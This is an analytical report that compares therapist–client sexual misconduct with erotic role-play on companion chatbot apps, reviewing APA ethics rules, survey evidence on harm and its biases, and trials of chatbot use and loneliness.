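# Romantic and sexual role-play with companion chatbots compared with therapist sexual misconduct

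## Therapist sexual misconduct and companion apps: what is being compared

Therapist sexual misconduct is any sexual contact with a client, or sexualised behaviour towards one, by a therapist, even if the client initiates it. All the major mental-health professions forbid it, and researchers have studied its effects on clients for several decades. A companion app offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or character for ongoing personal conversation. Some users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI flirt with the chatbot or treat it as a boyfriend or girlfriend. Some also engage in erotic role-play (ERP), in which the user and the chatbot act out a sexual scene in writing or speech.

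In both therapy and companion apps, sex may enter a relationship in which one side already knows far more than the other. A client tells a therapist things that few other people know and learns little about the therapist in return. A companion app's user may confide just as much to a character whose reported feelings and memories are invented, while the company that runs the app holds the record of the conversation. The apps have had mass audiences for only a few years, so the older research on therapy might serve as a warning about them. That depends on what causes the harm. Some causes may be present wherever a lonely or distressed person confides in something that answers sexually, while others may require a human professional who breaks a promise.

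### What the professional rules forbid

The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, has four standards on therapist sexual misconduct in the ethics code that took effect in January 2017. Standard 10.05 covers current clients and allows no exception. Alexander (2019), in *I Would Never Do That!*, quotes it as "Psychologists do not engage in sexual intimacies with current therapy clients/patients". Standard 10.06 extends the ban to people the psychologist knows to be a current client's close relatives, guardians or significant others, and a psychologist may not end the therapy to get round it. Standard 10.07 bars psychologists from accepting former sexual partners as therapy clients.

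Standard 10.08 deals with former clients. For at least two years after therapy ends, sexual intimacies remain forbidden. After that they remain forbidden "except in the most unusual circumstances", and a psychologist who claims such circumstances must have had no sexual contact with the former client in the meantime and must demonstrate that there has been no exploitation. The code lists seven factors for judging this:

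- the time that has passed since therapy ended;
- the nature, duration and intensity of the therapy;
- the circumstances in which it ended;
- the client's personal history;
- the client's current mental state;
- the likelihood of harm to the client;
- anything the therapist said or did during therapy to suggest a later sexual or romantic relationship.

Not everyone has accepted the two-year rule, which was already in the APA's 1992 code, according to The Jung Page's *Lust, Love and Countertransference*. Psychiatrists, who have a separate association, had a stricter rule in 1993, which barred sex with current and former patients with no time limit, according to the encyclopedia article *Sexual Ethics and Professional Standards*. *Psychiatrist-Patient Boundary Issues Following Treatment Termination* reports that they had changed their position on former patients several times. Among psychologists,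 Alexander reports, some believe "once a client, always a client" and would not allow such a relationship however much time has passed. The disagreement is about how long a therapist's influence lasts after therapy ends, and it assumes that the two people might eventually meet on ordinary terms. A companion app does not offer that possibility, because the company continues to supply the character for as long as the user keeps the account.

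The American Psychological Association's draft revision of its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (December 2024) combines the four standards into one and replaces "sexual intimacies" with the broader "sexual or sexualized conduct". The clause on former clients includes text messages as an example. The draft keeps the two-year rule for psychologists who provide mental-health treatment. Under one of the draft's non-binding principles, psychologists who help develop conversational AI should make reasonable efforts to keep it in line with the code's core principles. This would apply to a psychologist who advised a companion-app company, but not to the company itself.

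No revised code appears to have replaced the 2017 text. Public comment on the draft closed in March 2025. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported in August 2025 that the task force expected to finish its review in late 2025 or early 2026 and then release a new draft for comment. The American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a convention programme, still listed the task force as discussing a "current draft" in August 2026. Standards 10.05 to 10.08 are therefore the rules to compare with for now.

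The change of wording in the draft matters here because a chatbot can offer only words, sounds and pictures, so the comparison would fail if misconduct required touch. Specialists already use a wider definition. Christine Courtois, a psychologist who works on trauma, writes for the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS) that a sexual boundary violation occurs when a clinician exploits any aspect of a client's sexuality for personal gain. This definition covers sexualised words and pictures. A therapist who sent a client the kind of message a companion app produces in an erotic scene would therefore commit misconduct, even if the two were not in the same room.

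### How the ban entered the codes

The prohibition on sex with patients is far older than the profession of psychology. The Hippocratic Oath forbade physicians to have sex with people in the houses they visited, and Freud cautioned his followers against involvement with patients, though many ignored him. Courtois writes for ISTSS that in the 1960s and 1970s, some American humanistic therapists encouraged nude encounter groups, and even sex between therapist and patient, as a way to shed inhibitions.

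American courts heard several cases in the same period. In 1973 the Kansas Supreme Court allowed a psychologist's licence to be revoked after he had attempted sexual intimacies with clients. In *Roy v. Hartogs* (1975) a woman alleged that her psychiatrist had used intercourse as a treatment for her sexual problems and that this had made her illness worse. The feminist movement attacked the common belief that women who brought such complaints were acting out fantasies. The APA added an explicit ban to its code in 1977.

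The ban is based more on the therapist's position than on the sex itself. In the same article for ISTSS, Courtois points to the therapist's greater power, status and knowledge, and concludes that a client cannot give consent and that the professional is always responsible for keeping the boundary. Sexual contact is therefore defined as misconduct no matter who began it.

### How a companion app works

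A companion app runs on a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which words are likely to follow. The same model can produce the sentences of a tax adviser or a lover, depending largely on the text that the app places before the conversation. That text gives the chatbot its persona, the character it is set up to play, with a name, a manner of speaking, a past and a relationship to the user.

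Replika offers each user one chatbot to customise, while users of Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, write personas for one another. According to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a creator must enter a name and a greeting, and may add a tagline, a description, a fuller definition and other settings. The platform feeds these entries to its language model. The character is public unless the creator chooses otherwise, and a conversation with it usually opens with the creator's greeting. The platform has more than 20 million active users and 18 million such characters.

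After the greeting, the process repeats with every message. The app typically sends the model the persona, the recent conversation and some stored facts about the user, and the model generates the next reply from these. The user experiences the stored facts as memory. A character can ask on Monday about Friday's funeral because the app saved that fact and included it in what it sent to the model.

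Companies shape the result in other ways too. Relationship settings change the persona, so the same chatbot can answer as a friend or a spouse. Companies may require a subscription for some of these settings, or for longer memory and voice calls. Content filters block or rewrite certain material during character creation or conversation, but they work unevenly. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI uses a basic keyword filter against slurs and profanity in persona descriptions, yet they found a character described as a "pedophile", which the platform had not removed several months after they reported it.

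### What the apps permit, and who uses them for romance

Replika is more permissive than Character.AI. Its maker, Luka, markets it to adults and has sold romantic relationship settings as part of a subscription. Luka removed erotic role-play in 2023 but soon restored it for existing customers. Character.AI allows romance but forbids sexually explicit material, and in October 2025 the company announced that it would ban users under 18. Other companies sell companions for romance rather than general friendship. Candy AI advertises artificial girlfriends, and in July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added Ani, an animated companion written as a possessive girlfriend, to its Grok app.

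Sexual role-play can occur even on a platform that bans explicit material. Kieserman and colleagues collected the descriptions of 5.8 million Character.AI characters between April and August 2025 and analysed 1,468 of the most popular and a random sample of 1,000. They also read 2,078 posts from Reddit forums about the platform. The two main uses they identified were intimate role-play and collaborative storytelling. The typical intimate character was a young man, such as a boyfriend, husband or gangster, and the scenario often put the user in a weaker position, for instance as his assistant. Some users complained that the chatbots pushed scenes too far into sex or violence, while many others complained that they did not go far enough.

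These descriptions record what creators wanted a character to do, not what the chatbots went on to write, and people who post on Reddit may be unusual users. Still, the finding complicates the comparison with therapy. The inequality between therapist and client is part of their real relationship, whereas a user who plays the gangster's assistant has often chosen inequality as part of the story. That choice does not show whether the company has power over her.

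In a 2025 survey report, *Counterfeit Connections*, Brian Willoughby, Jason Carroll and colleagues reported that 19% of American adults had at some time chatted with an AI system that simulated a romantic partner. Among people aged 18 to 30, the figures were 31% for men and 23% for women. These figures include people who tried it only once, so the number in a lasting relationship with a chatbot must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

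The most familiar figure for teenagers is misleading as a measure of romantic use because it covers use of any kind. Kieserman and colleagues cite an estimate that 72% of American teenagers had interacted with an AI companion by spring 2025. Common Sense Media, the child-safety organisation behind the survey, put the share who used companions for social purposes at about a third, which included friendship, emotional support and conversation practice as well as romance. Later in 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked American high-school students about romantic relationships with AI, and about one in five said that they or someone they knew had had one. Several students may have had the same classmate in mind, so this is not a rate of use, though romantic use among teenagers is clearly not negligible.

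### Where the two cases differ

A chatbot has no body, so the comparison excludes physical assault, infection and pregnancy. Any injury has to come through words, images and how the user interprets them.

A companion chatbot also has no licence. If it turns a conversation sexual, the user can write to customer support or delete the app, whereas a client whose therapist makes advances can complain to a board with the power to end the therapist's career. Alexander notes that psychologists in Colorado must explain in the first session how to report sexual intimacies.

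The chatbot also has no sexual desire. Courtois, writing for ISTSS, describes a range of offending therapists, from the lovesick novice who hopes to rescue a patient to the deliberate predator, and all of them get something from the client. A chatbot produces the sentence "I want you" because its persona and the preceding conversation make that sentence likely. The company stands to gain, since it may earn more when users stay and pay. On Character.AI, the stranger who wrote the persona is also involved. Kieserman and colleagues found no clear agreement among users about whether the platform, the character's creator or the user is responsible for unwanted output, a question that hardly arises in therapy.

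The last difference is what the user wants. People go to a therapist for treatment, and a therapist who offers sex has replaced that treatment with something else. Many people open a companion app because they want romance or sex, and in that case the app is supplying what they asked for. How far the comparison with therapy holds therefore depends a good deal on the user, and this report will return to three of them.

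One kind of user has chosen a lover, such as a girlfriend or a mafia boyfriend, from the app's settings. She knows that a program writes the replies, and she wants the scene to be sexual. Her position is close to that of someone who reads or writes erotic fiction, except that the chatbot replies to her by name and stores details about her.

Another user wanted a friend or some support. He might have installed the app after a divorce and talked about the divorce for weeks before he or the chatbot turned the conversation romantic. He never asked for treatment and nobody promised him any, but he resembles a client because he disclosed a great deal before sex came up.

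The third believes that the persona is a therapist. Character.AI users have created characters that are presented as psychologists, and a distressed or very young person may believe the title. If such a character turns sexual, the user's experience may be close to that of a client whose therapist does the same, although no therapist exists and no one has taken on a therapist's duties.

The survey figures do not separate these groups, and one person can move between them. Someone who joined Replika for company and paid for the partner setting two months later did choose a lover, but only after the app had become the place where he talked about his troubles.

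## What studies of therapist–client sex found, and how far they can be trusted

Researchers cannot assign clients at random to have sex with their therapists, so they have had to ask people about it afterwards. Most of the asking took place in the United States between the 1960s and the 1990s. In some surveys therapists reported on their own conduct. In others they reported on clients who had come to them after sex with an earlier therapist, and only a few researchers went to the clients themselves. (Most of this literature calls clients "patients". The two words mean the same here.)

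In *Sex Between Therapists and Clients*, Kenneth Pope, a psychologist who carried out several of the main studies, pools the national surveys of therapists. About 4.4% of therapists (7% of the men and 1.5% of the women) reported anonymously that they had had sex with a client. The true share may well have been higher, since these figures count only therapists who admitted it. Pope's 1990 research review, *Therapist-patient Sexual Involvement*, suggests that the practice may have declined significantly over the previous twelve years.

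At first, psychologists' organisations did not want such figures known, and researchers had difficulty publishing on the subject. In the late 1960s B. Forer surveyed members of two Los Angeles associations, with the approval of both, and found a relatively high rate of sex with patients. In October 1968 the board of directors forbade him to publish the result or present it at conferences, as Pope recounts in *Therapist-Patient Sex as Sex Abuse* (1990). Three years later the psychologist Brownfain reviewed ten years of malpractice complaints for the profession's leading journal and mentioned no case in which anyone had believed the patient.

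### What later therapists reported

The best-known figures come from Pope and Vetter (1991), in *Prior Therapist-Patient Sexual Involvement Among Patients Seen by Psychologists*. They randomly selected 1,320 psychologists from the APA's membership directory who had a clinical or counselling doctorate and a licence and seemed to be in practice. They sent each a one-page form, kept short because earlier surveys on the subject had drawn few replies. About half (654) returned the form, and 647 of the forms were usable.

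About half of these psychologists (323) had seen at least one patient who had had sex with an earlier therapist. Together they reported 958 such patients, 87% of them women. In the psychologists' judgement the sex had harmed 866 of the 958, or 90%, and only 17% of those 866 had recovered completely. The form also asked about the patients' histories and what had become of them:

- 14% had attempted suicide, and 1% had killed themselves;
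- 11% had needed hospital treatment that the psychologist put down at least partly to the sexual involvement;
- 32% had experienced incest or other sexual abuse in childhood;
- 10% had experienced rape before the involvement with the therapist;
- 5% were minors when it happened;
- 3% had married the therapist;
- 12% had made a formal complaint.

The psychologists believed that another 42 patients had made false allegations, which was 4% of the 1,000 cases they reported.

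The share harmed varied with the patient's sex and with whether the sexual relationship began before or after therapy ended.

| Patients whom later psychologists judged harmed | Began before therapy ended | Began only after therapy ended |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 95% | 80% |
| Men | 80% | 86% |

Waiting until therapy had ended was associated with less harm for women but not for men. Pope and Vetter could not explain the difference and warned that it might be an accident of the sample, which included only about 125 men. They also did not ask how long after therapy the relationship had started, so the 80% and 86% figures cannot be used to judge whether two years is a sensible limit.

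All of these findings are the opinions of later therapists, and the survey form defined neither sexual intimacy nor harm. One psychologist could count a single kiss as intimacy while another counted only an affair, and a few bad weeks could be recorded as harm just as a lasting depression could. This limits the comparison with chatbots, because nobody can tell whether any of the 958 patients had experienced only sexual talk, the one kind of misconduct a chatbot could imitate.

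Such opinions can err in either direction. Holroyd and Bouhoutsos found in 1985 that therapists who had themselves had sex with patients tended to see no harm in other therapists' cases. A psychologist convinced that such sex always does damage could see harm where there was none. In Pope and Vetter's data, three psychologists who had each seen only one such patient reported that the patient had been a minor at the time and had not been harmed, a judgment many clinicians would question.

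Two of the most quoted numbers also mean less than they seem to. The survey counted hospital stays only if they resulted at least partly from the sexual involvement, but the 14% who had attempted suicide includes attempts made for any reason. Pope's later chapter lists a raised risk of suicide among the common reactions and states that the risk is higher than in other groups of patients, but the 1991 survey had no comparison group.

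The recovery figure depends on when the psychologist last saw the patient. Someone who recovered two years after leaving treatment would still count as unrecovered. Pope and Vetter point out that harm can also be delayed, sometimes for years. A psychologist who saw the patient only before it appeared would have recorded none.

### Studies that asked other people

Bouhoutsos and colleagues had asked psychologists in California similar questions in 1983. According to Pope and Vetter, about 45% of those who replied had treated a patient who had been sexually involved with a previous therapist, and 11% of the patients had needed hospital treatment, the same percentage as in the national survey. The match is limited reassurance, because only 16% of the Californian psychologists replied and both surveys reached patients through later therapists, so both would miss patients who never saw another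 therapist. The Californian researchers acknowledged, "We do not know the effects for patients who did not return to therapy" (quoted in *Therapist-Patient Sex as Sex Abuse*).

In *Effects of practitioners' sexual misconduct*, Luepker (1999) surveyed women from a clinic population of 107, all of whom had come with problems related to sexual misconduct by a practitioner. Of the 87 women who received the questionnaire, 55 returned it. Their average age when the sexual contact took place was 31.6, and they answered 180 items about their lives before and after it. They reported more post-traumatic stress disorder, major depression and suicidal feeling afterwards, more use of prescription drugs, more worry about alcohol, and more disruption in their relationships and work. Most had since used at least 100 hours of professional help over three years or more.

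Luepker asked the women about their lives before the misconduct, which improves on the surveys of therapists because each woman serves as her own comparison. But the women described both periods from memory, and people who have been through something terrible may remember their earlier lives as better than they were. Eighteen percent, about ten women, also reported sexual misconduct by a professional they saw later, which may have caused some of their symptoms. Every woman in the clinic had sought help for this problem, so Luepker's results describe serious cases but cannot show what proportion of cases are serious.

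A comparison group would help more. Feldman-Summers and Jones used comparison groups in 1984, and Pope's chapter describes two kinds that researchers have matched with the clients of offending therapists: patients who had sex with a treating physician who was not a therapist, and therapy patients who had no sexual contact with their therapist. The first group could show whether sex with a therapist is more damaging than sex with another trusted professional. The second shows how therapy patients fare without such contact, which matters because they are often unwell to begin with. Pope gives no results for either comparison, and even closely matched groups may differ in ways nobody measured.

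Patients' own reports are only slightly less negative than the therapists'. *Sexual violence perpetrated by health professionals* (Fávero, Gomes and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study of patients in which 86.5% had suffered negative results, including mistrust, isolation, shame, fear and suicidal tendencies. This partly answers the concern that later therapists saw harm in their patients that wasn't there. It doesn't address selection bias, because people with painful experiences have more reason to answer such a survey.

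The sex researchers William Masters and Virginia Johnson were surprised by how many participants had had sex with a therapist when they collected sexual histories for their books of 1966 and 1970. They could compare these accounts with accounts of marriage, affairs, rape and incest from the same population, and they thought the consequences were so bad that offenders should be sued for rape rather than malpractice. Their findings are useful corroboration because the participants had not come forward as victims of therapists, though Pope reports their conclusion without a rate of harm.

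One survey comes close to a fair sample of the public. For *#patientstoo* (Clemens, Brähler and Fegert, 2021), a research institute randomly selected households across Germany in early 2020. The interviewers described the study as one about psychological health and well-being, so nobody joined because of an experience with a therapist. Of 2,503 people, 28 women and 10 men reported sexual contact with a health professional during treatment. Thirty-six of these 38 named the profession, and seven said psychotherapist. Seven is a high number given that only 7 to 10% of Germans have ever had psychotherapy.

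Clemens and colleagues did not ask how the contact had affected people, so their survey cannot provide the missing rate of harm. It does include people whom clinics may not see. Slightly more than half of those who were adults at the time described the contact as consensual, and Somer and Nachmani also heard accounts of both romance and abuse from former clients. Clemens and colleagues do not accept that such contact can be consensual. They suggest that some patients did not understand their own vulnerability, that some may have known the professional before treatment, and that others may have been avoiding feelings of fear and powerlessness. Any of these explanations could be right, but none shows how the patients were doing afterwards.

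The survey also shows why nobody has measured harm in a representative sample. At the German rate, a researcher would have to question about 36,000 people to find 100 who had had sex with a psychotherapist.

### Ten common reactions

Numbers apart, clinicians have described what the harm is like. Pope's chapter sets out ten reactions that are common after sex with a therapist, though not universal:

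- ambivalence, often a wish to escape the therapist together with a wish to protect him;
- cognitive dysfunction, such as flashbacks and trouble concentrating;
- emotional lability, meaning strong feelings that arrive suddenly and without evident cause;
- emptiness and isolation;
- impaired ability to trust;
- guilt;
- increased risk of suicide;
- role reversal and boundary confusion;
- sexual confusion;
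- suppressed anger.

Pope explains impaired trust by comparing therapy with surgery. A surgical patient lets a stranger cut her open because she believes the operation will help and the surgeon will not take advantage of her. A therapy client opens up emotionally for the same reasons. If the therapist exploits that trust for sex, she may stop trusting professionals in general, including those who could treat the damage. The women in Luepker's study contacted more than two professionals on average before they found satisfactory help.

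Pope considers the guilt irrational because keeping sex out of therapy is always the therapist's job, but clients feel it anyway. The psychiatrist Virginia Davidson saw a likeness to rape, in that the woman suspects she caused the seduction and expects other people to think so too. By consulting a therapist, she has also already given some evidence of being troubled, and the therapist can use what he knows about her if she complains.

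Role reversal begins in the sessions, which are supposed to serve the client but come to serve the therapist once he wants sex from her. Clients are meant to carry what they learn in therapy into the rest of their lives, and Pope argues that they carry the role reversal with them too. The ordinary limits that protect a client with other people may stop working or begin to work against her.

Janet Sonne led therapy groups at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1982 and 1983 for patients who had been sexually involved with their therapists. She found several forms of sexual confusion. Women had become wary of their sexual impulses or disgusted by them. Some who had considered themselves heterosexual before an involvement with a female therapist were no longer sure. Other patients came to believe they were good only for giving sexual pleasure. A few described themselves as sexually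 aroused whenever they felt angry or afraid.

Pope's list is a guide for clinicians to the reactions they may see, and he gives a frequency only for the risk of suicide. Most of the reactions are not specific to abuse by a therapist. Pope finds the same ambivalence in incest survivors and battered women, and depressed people may also feel empty, guilty and alone. Role reversal, as Pope describes it, requires a professional role to reverse, but a person could feel guilty or ashamed about an erotic scene with a chatbot in which no professional had any part.

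### How missing patients could change the rate

The surveys of later therapists could count only people who went back into therapy. If those who were harmed were more likely to go back, the surveys overstate the harm. This would be selection bias, an error that arises when the people studied differ from the people the conclusion is about.

Suppose 100 clients have had sex with a therapist and 60 of them were harmed by it. If 60% of the harmed clients go back into therapy but only 10% of the unharmed ones do, later therapists will see 36 harmed clients and 4 unharmed ones. A survey of those therapists would find harm in 36 of 40 cases, or 90%. That is the figure in Pope and Vetter, although the true rate in this example is 60%.

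The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the number of harmed people for each unharmed one:

odds among patients seen later = odds among all patients × (return rate of the harmed ÷ return rate of the unharmed)

A 90% rate of harm is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1. In the example, harmed patients are six times as likely to return as unharmed ones, so the odds of harm among all patients are 9 ÷ 6, or 1.5 to 1, which is a rate of 60%. This figure changes with the assumed ratio.

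| How likely harmed clients are to reach a later therapist, compared with unharmed ones | True share harmed, if later therapists see 90% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 95% |
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 3 times as likely | 75% |
| 6 times as likely | 60% |
| 9 times as likely | 50% |

Nobody has measured the ratio, but there are good reasons to expect it to exceed one. People go to therapists because they feel bad, and clients who aren't troubled by the affair may never need another therapist. If they do see one about something else, they may not mention the affair, so the survey would not count them. But some clients may stay away because the harm was severe enough to destroy their trust in therapists, and those who killed themselves are also missing from the survey. These cases lower the ratio, which is why the table has a row above 90%.

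Even if the bias is strong, the findings imply a good deal of serious harm. In the example, later therapists see 40 of every 100 clients. If 11% of those 40 need hospital treatment because of the earlier therapist, that is between four and five of every 100 clients, even on the unlikely assumption that none of the other 60 ever needs it.

### Whether earlier abuse explains the harm

In the national survey, 32% of the patients had a history of sexual abuse in childhood, which can produce many of the same symptoms as sex with a therapist. Pope and Vetter accept that in such cases it may be extremely difficult to tell which harm came from the childhood abuse and which from the therapist. They asked only for the total number of patients in each category, so their data cannot link a patient's history to that patient's outcome. They also did not ask how common childhood abuse was among the psychologists'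 other patients, so the survey cannot show whether 32% is unusually high.

Earlier sexual abuse cannot account for most of the harm that the psychologists reported. They judged only 92 of the 958 patients unharmed, and about 650 patients had no reported history of childhood abuse. Even if all 92 unharmed patients were in that group, the psychologists found harm in at least 86% of it. Excluding patients who had experienced rape as well lowers the minimum only to about 83%, even assuming that no patient had experienced both. Other troubles, such as those that led the patients to seek therapy, might account for more of the harm. A psychologist who first met these patients years later had to guess how they would have fared with a decent therapist.

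Offending therapists may also prefer clients with a history of abuse, in which case some of the harm attributed to the misconduct would have come from the earlier abuse. However, Janet Wohlberg reports that Gary Schoener and his colleagues at a counselling centre in Minneapolis concluded in 1989 that no characteristic of a client predicts sexual involvement with a therapist. They had worked with more than 2,000 victims and surveyed the literature. If they are right, victims start out much like other clients, which would make comparisons with other therapy patients fairer but would not show how any particular client would have fared without the misconduct. Earlier abuse can also make the effects of misconduct worse, and in that case the therapist has still done harm.

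### The critics and the replies

Williams (1995), in *How Useful Are Clinical Reports concerning the Consequences of Therapist-Patient Sex?*, argued that an accurate rate of harm in the general population cannot be established. He added that outrage at the breach of ethics must be kept separate from the assessment of symptoms and should not change the standards of validity that authors adopt for clinical reports. He was right about the rate, as the table above illustrates. His warning about outrage is also sound, because a clinician who thinks an act monstrous may find it hard to believe that anyone came through it well.

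Pope had answered such objections in advance. In *Therapist-Patient Sex as Sex Abuse* he compared them with the tobacco industry's defence. Smokers choose to smoke, and no scientist has randomly assigned people to smoke for decades, so the industry could always say that the evidence fell short of the strictest standard. Riskin had even proposed in 1979 that researchers randomly assign patients to therapy with or without sex. Pope thought that no single method was conclusive, but he noted that researchers had studied both patients who returned to therapy and patients who did not, used matched groups, and gathered evidence from patients, later therapists and independent clinicians. He also noticed a double standard in the older writing on incest, where a psychiatric textbook criticised the sampling in studies that found harm and then repeated claims of benefit.

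The analogy with tobacco holds only in part. Consistent results from differently chosen samples can establish that something injures people, even without an experiment. But smoking researchers could also follow large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, including those who stayed well, and work out how much smoking raised the risk. Nobody has done this for clients of offending therapists. Pope and Vetter defended a ban even if many clients escape unharmed, and they asked for exceptional caution with their own figures.

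Kroll (2001), in *Boundary Violations*, attacked guidelines that told therapists to stay neutral, reveal little about themselves and never vary their fees. These rules were justified partly by the claim that small departures from them lead towards sexual misconduct. Kroll said he was not questioning the prohibition on sex itself, but he objected to reasoning backwards from cases of misconduct. Even if nearly every such case begins with small kindnesses, we can't tell whether kindness is a danger without knowing how many kind therapists never exploit anybody. He also cited research in which trauma patients minded an unexplained refusal to answer a personal question or to allow non-sexual touch more than they minded a limited disclosure.

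Gabbard (2001) replied in *Boundaries, Culture, and Psychotherapy* that he agreed with most of this. He wrote that it would be absurd to claim that every therapist who bends a rule ends in serious misconduct, just as not everyone who uses marijuana goes on to heroin. But he defended the slippery slope as an early warning. He had evaluated or treated nearly 150 therapists who had committed boundary violations, and most had been convinced they were acting for the patient's good. A therapist who notices he is doing something unusual for one patient has a reason to consult a colleague before he deceives himself further.

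Kroll's statistical argument is stronger, because bad cases alone can't be used to estimate how often a first step leads to sex. Gabbard's advice to talk to a colleague is sensible even without that number, since it takes little effort. The same caution applies to companion apps. Their chatbots are affectionate and forthcoming with nearly everyone, so cases in which an affectionate conversation ended badly cannot establish that the affection was the danger.

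### Several possible causes at once

Despite these doubts, serious harm is common, though its exact rate is unknown. For later therapists to see harm in 90% of cases when the true share was only 10%, harmed clients would have to be 81 times as likely as unharmed ones to reach another therapist and disclose the sex. The psychologists' judgements of harm could also be wrong, but patients themselves describe much the same injuries.

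Which part of the experience causes the harm is also unknown. When a therapist starts a sexual relationship with a client, he breaks a promise to look after her, and she no longer receives real treatment, though she may go on paying for it. He may persuade her to keep the relationship secret to protect his career. She may also experience physical contact she did not want, the relationship may end, and the people she tells may blame her. The surveys recorded how clients fared after all of this and could not separate the effects of each part.

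Some patients began a sexual relationship with their therapist only after therapy had ended, so they had no current treatment to lose. Psychologists they saw later still judged that at least 80% of them had been harmed. If that figure is even roughly right, losing treatment cannot be the only cause of harm. But the figure comes from the same self-selected patients, and the therapist's position, the secrecy and the end of the relationship might all have contributed. To separate these possible causes, a researcher would have to find clients who had experienced one without the others, such as those whose therapist had written them sexual messages but never touched them.

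## What studies of romantic chatbot use found about distress and dependence

Sexual role-play with a chatbot involves sexual words but no touch, so studies of its users could help show how sexual talk alone affects people, a question the therapy research left open. Chatbot researchers also have the advantage that they can randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not. They have run trials on loneliness, wellbeing and dependence, but no trial appears to have assigned anyone to a romantic or sexual chatbot. The evidence on romance comes from interviews, a survey and a very large number of Reddit posts.

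### Trials of everyday conversation

The largest trial was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Some participants discussed whatever they liked, some received an impersonal topic each day, and others received a personal one, such as what they were most grateful for.

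The researchers measured loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4 and emotional dependence on a scale of 1 to 5. People score high on dependence if they feel they need the chatbot and are distressed when separated from it. A separate scale measures problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

Loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season might explain the fall, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. The comparisons between groups are more informative. The table gives regression coefficients, which estimate the difference in final scores after adjusting for starting scores. The first three rows also adjust for time spent chatting.

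| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics, against free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Neutral voice, against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

Personal topics and an expressive voice make ChatGPT more like a companion, yet both were associated with slightly less dependence. However, this result comes from an analysis that held time spent constant, and participants with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 minutes for those who typed. If an engaging voice keeps people talking and long conversations make them dependent, the analysis leaves out that part of the voice's effect. The advantages of the voices also faded among heavier users.

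Participants chose how long to go on after the first five minutes, so the last row, which looks the most worrying, does not compare randomly assigned groups. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the team's preregistered questions, which concern voice and topic rather than time. Participants also averaged only 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so we can learn little from the trial about people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot.

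One incidental result, on the gender of the chatbot's voice, is more relevant to romance. The study randomly assigned each participant in the voice groups a voice that resembled a man's or a woman's. Those whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender finished lonelier (a coefficient of 0.17) and more dependent (0.16) than the others, and both differences are larger than any in the table. Perhaps some participants found the voice attractive, but the analysis did not test this. Fang and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. They checked many personal characteristics, and a few such checks will produce a striking result by chance.

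In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested Replika, which, unlike ChatGPT, is a companion app. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, they found no significant difference in loneliness between the two groups. On day 7, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for someone to talk to, for support and for company, averaging 1.95 on a 1-to-5 scale against 1.46 for the game players. The difference remained on day 14 but was gone by day 21. It is hard to say whether the stronger wish was a bad sign, since a person who wants company may call a friend.

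The trial had too few people to rule out a modest effect, and it did not reproduce the way many people use Replika. The researchers gave participants no role to play and asked them not to disclose sensitive information, which would have excluded uses such as talking for weeks about a recent divorce.

### Short-lived relief from loneliness

Other experiments have found that companion chatbots help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises research in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, both in single sessions and over a week. It worked better than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a chatbot built for practical tasks, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. The relief seemed to come from feeling heard. In a six-week study, students with a wellness companion app ended up with better emotional and general wellbeing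 than students without it.

In another experiment, texting daily with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a companion chatbot. But the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot retained conversations from one day to the next. If it did not, the experiment was a poor test of current companion apps.

These results and those of the Replika trial could both be correct, because a conversation can make someone feel less lonely that evening without leaving them less lonely three weeks later. The trial also compared Replika with daily word games, which are absorbing and may have helped the people who played them.

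This evidence gives some reason to doubt that a few minutes of friendly conversation with a chatbot each day does most adults much harm, but it is much less informative about users who have chosen a chatbot as a lover.

### Why heavy users might be lonelier

Heavy users of chatbots are often lonely. The chatbot may make them lonely, or they may seek it out because they are already lonely. Researchers call the second possibility reverse causation, because loneliness, the supposed effect, would be the cause.

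Suppose a man joins a trial like the one at MIT, and in the second week his girlfriend leaves him. He talks to the chatbot for longer each evening because he has nobody else to talk to. At the end of the month he is lonelier than at the start, and he has used the chatbot more than most participants. His heavy use will be associated with his loneliness in the data even if the chatbot made the month easier. Adjusting for his loneliness score at the start won't correct for this, because he wasn't lonely then.

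A survey that questions people only once has no starting score, so it is even harder to tell whether distress led to the chatbot use or resulted from it. Both can be true of the same person. A lonely man may turn to a chatbot for relief and then find less and less reason to go out.

Trial participants who had used companion chatbots before the study finished with higher emotional dependence (a coefficient of 0.12) and more problematic use (0.04). Fang and colleagues suggest that these people brought habits from their companions to ChatGPT. That may be right, but here too the result could arise because people who become attached to chatbots easily are more likely to have tried a companion.

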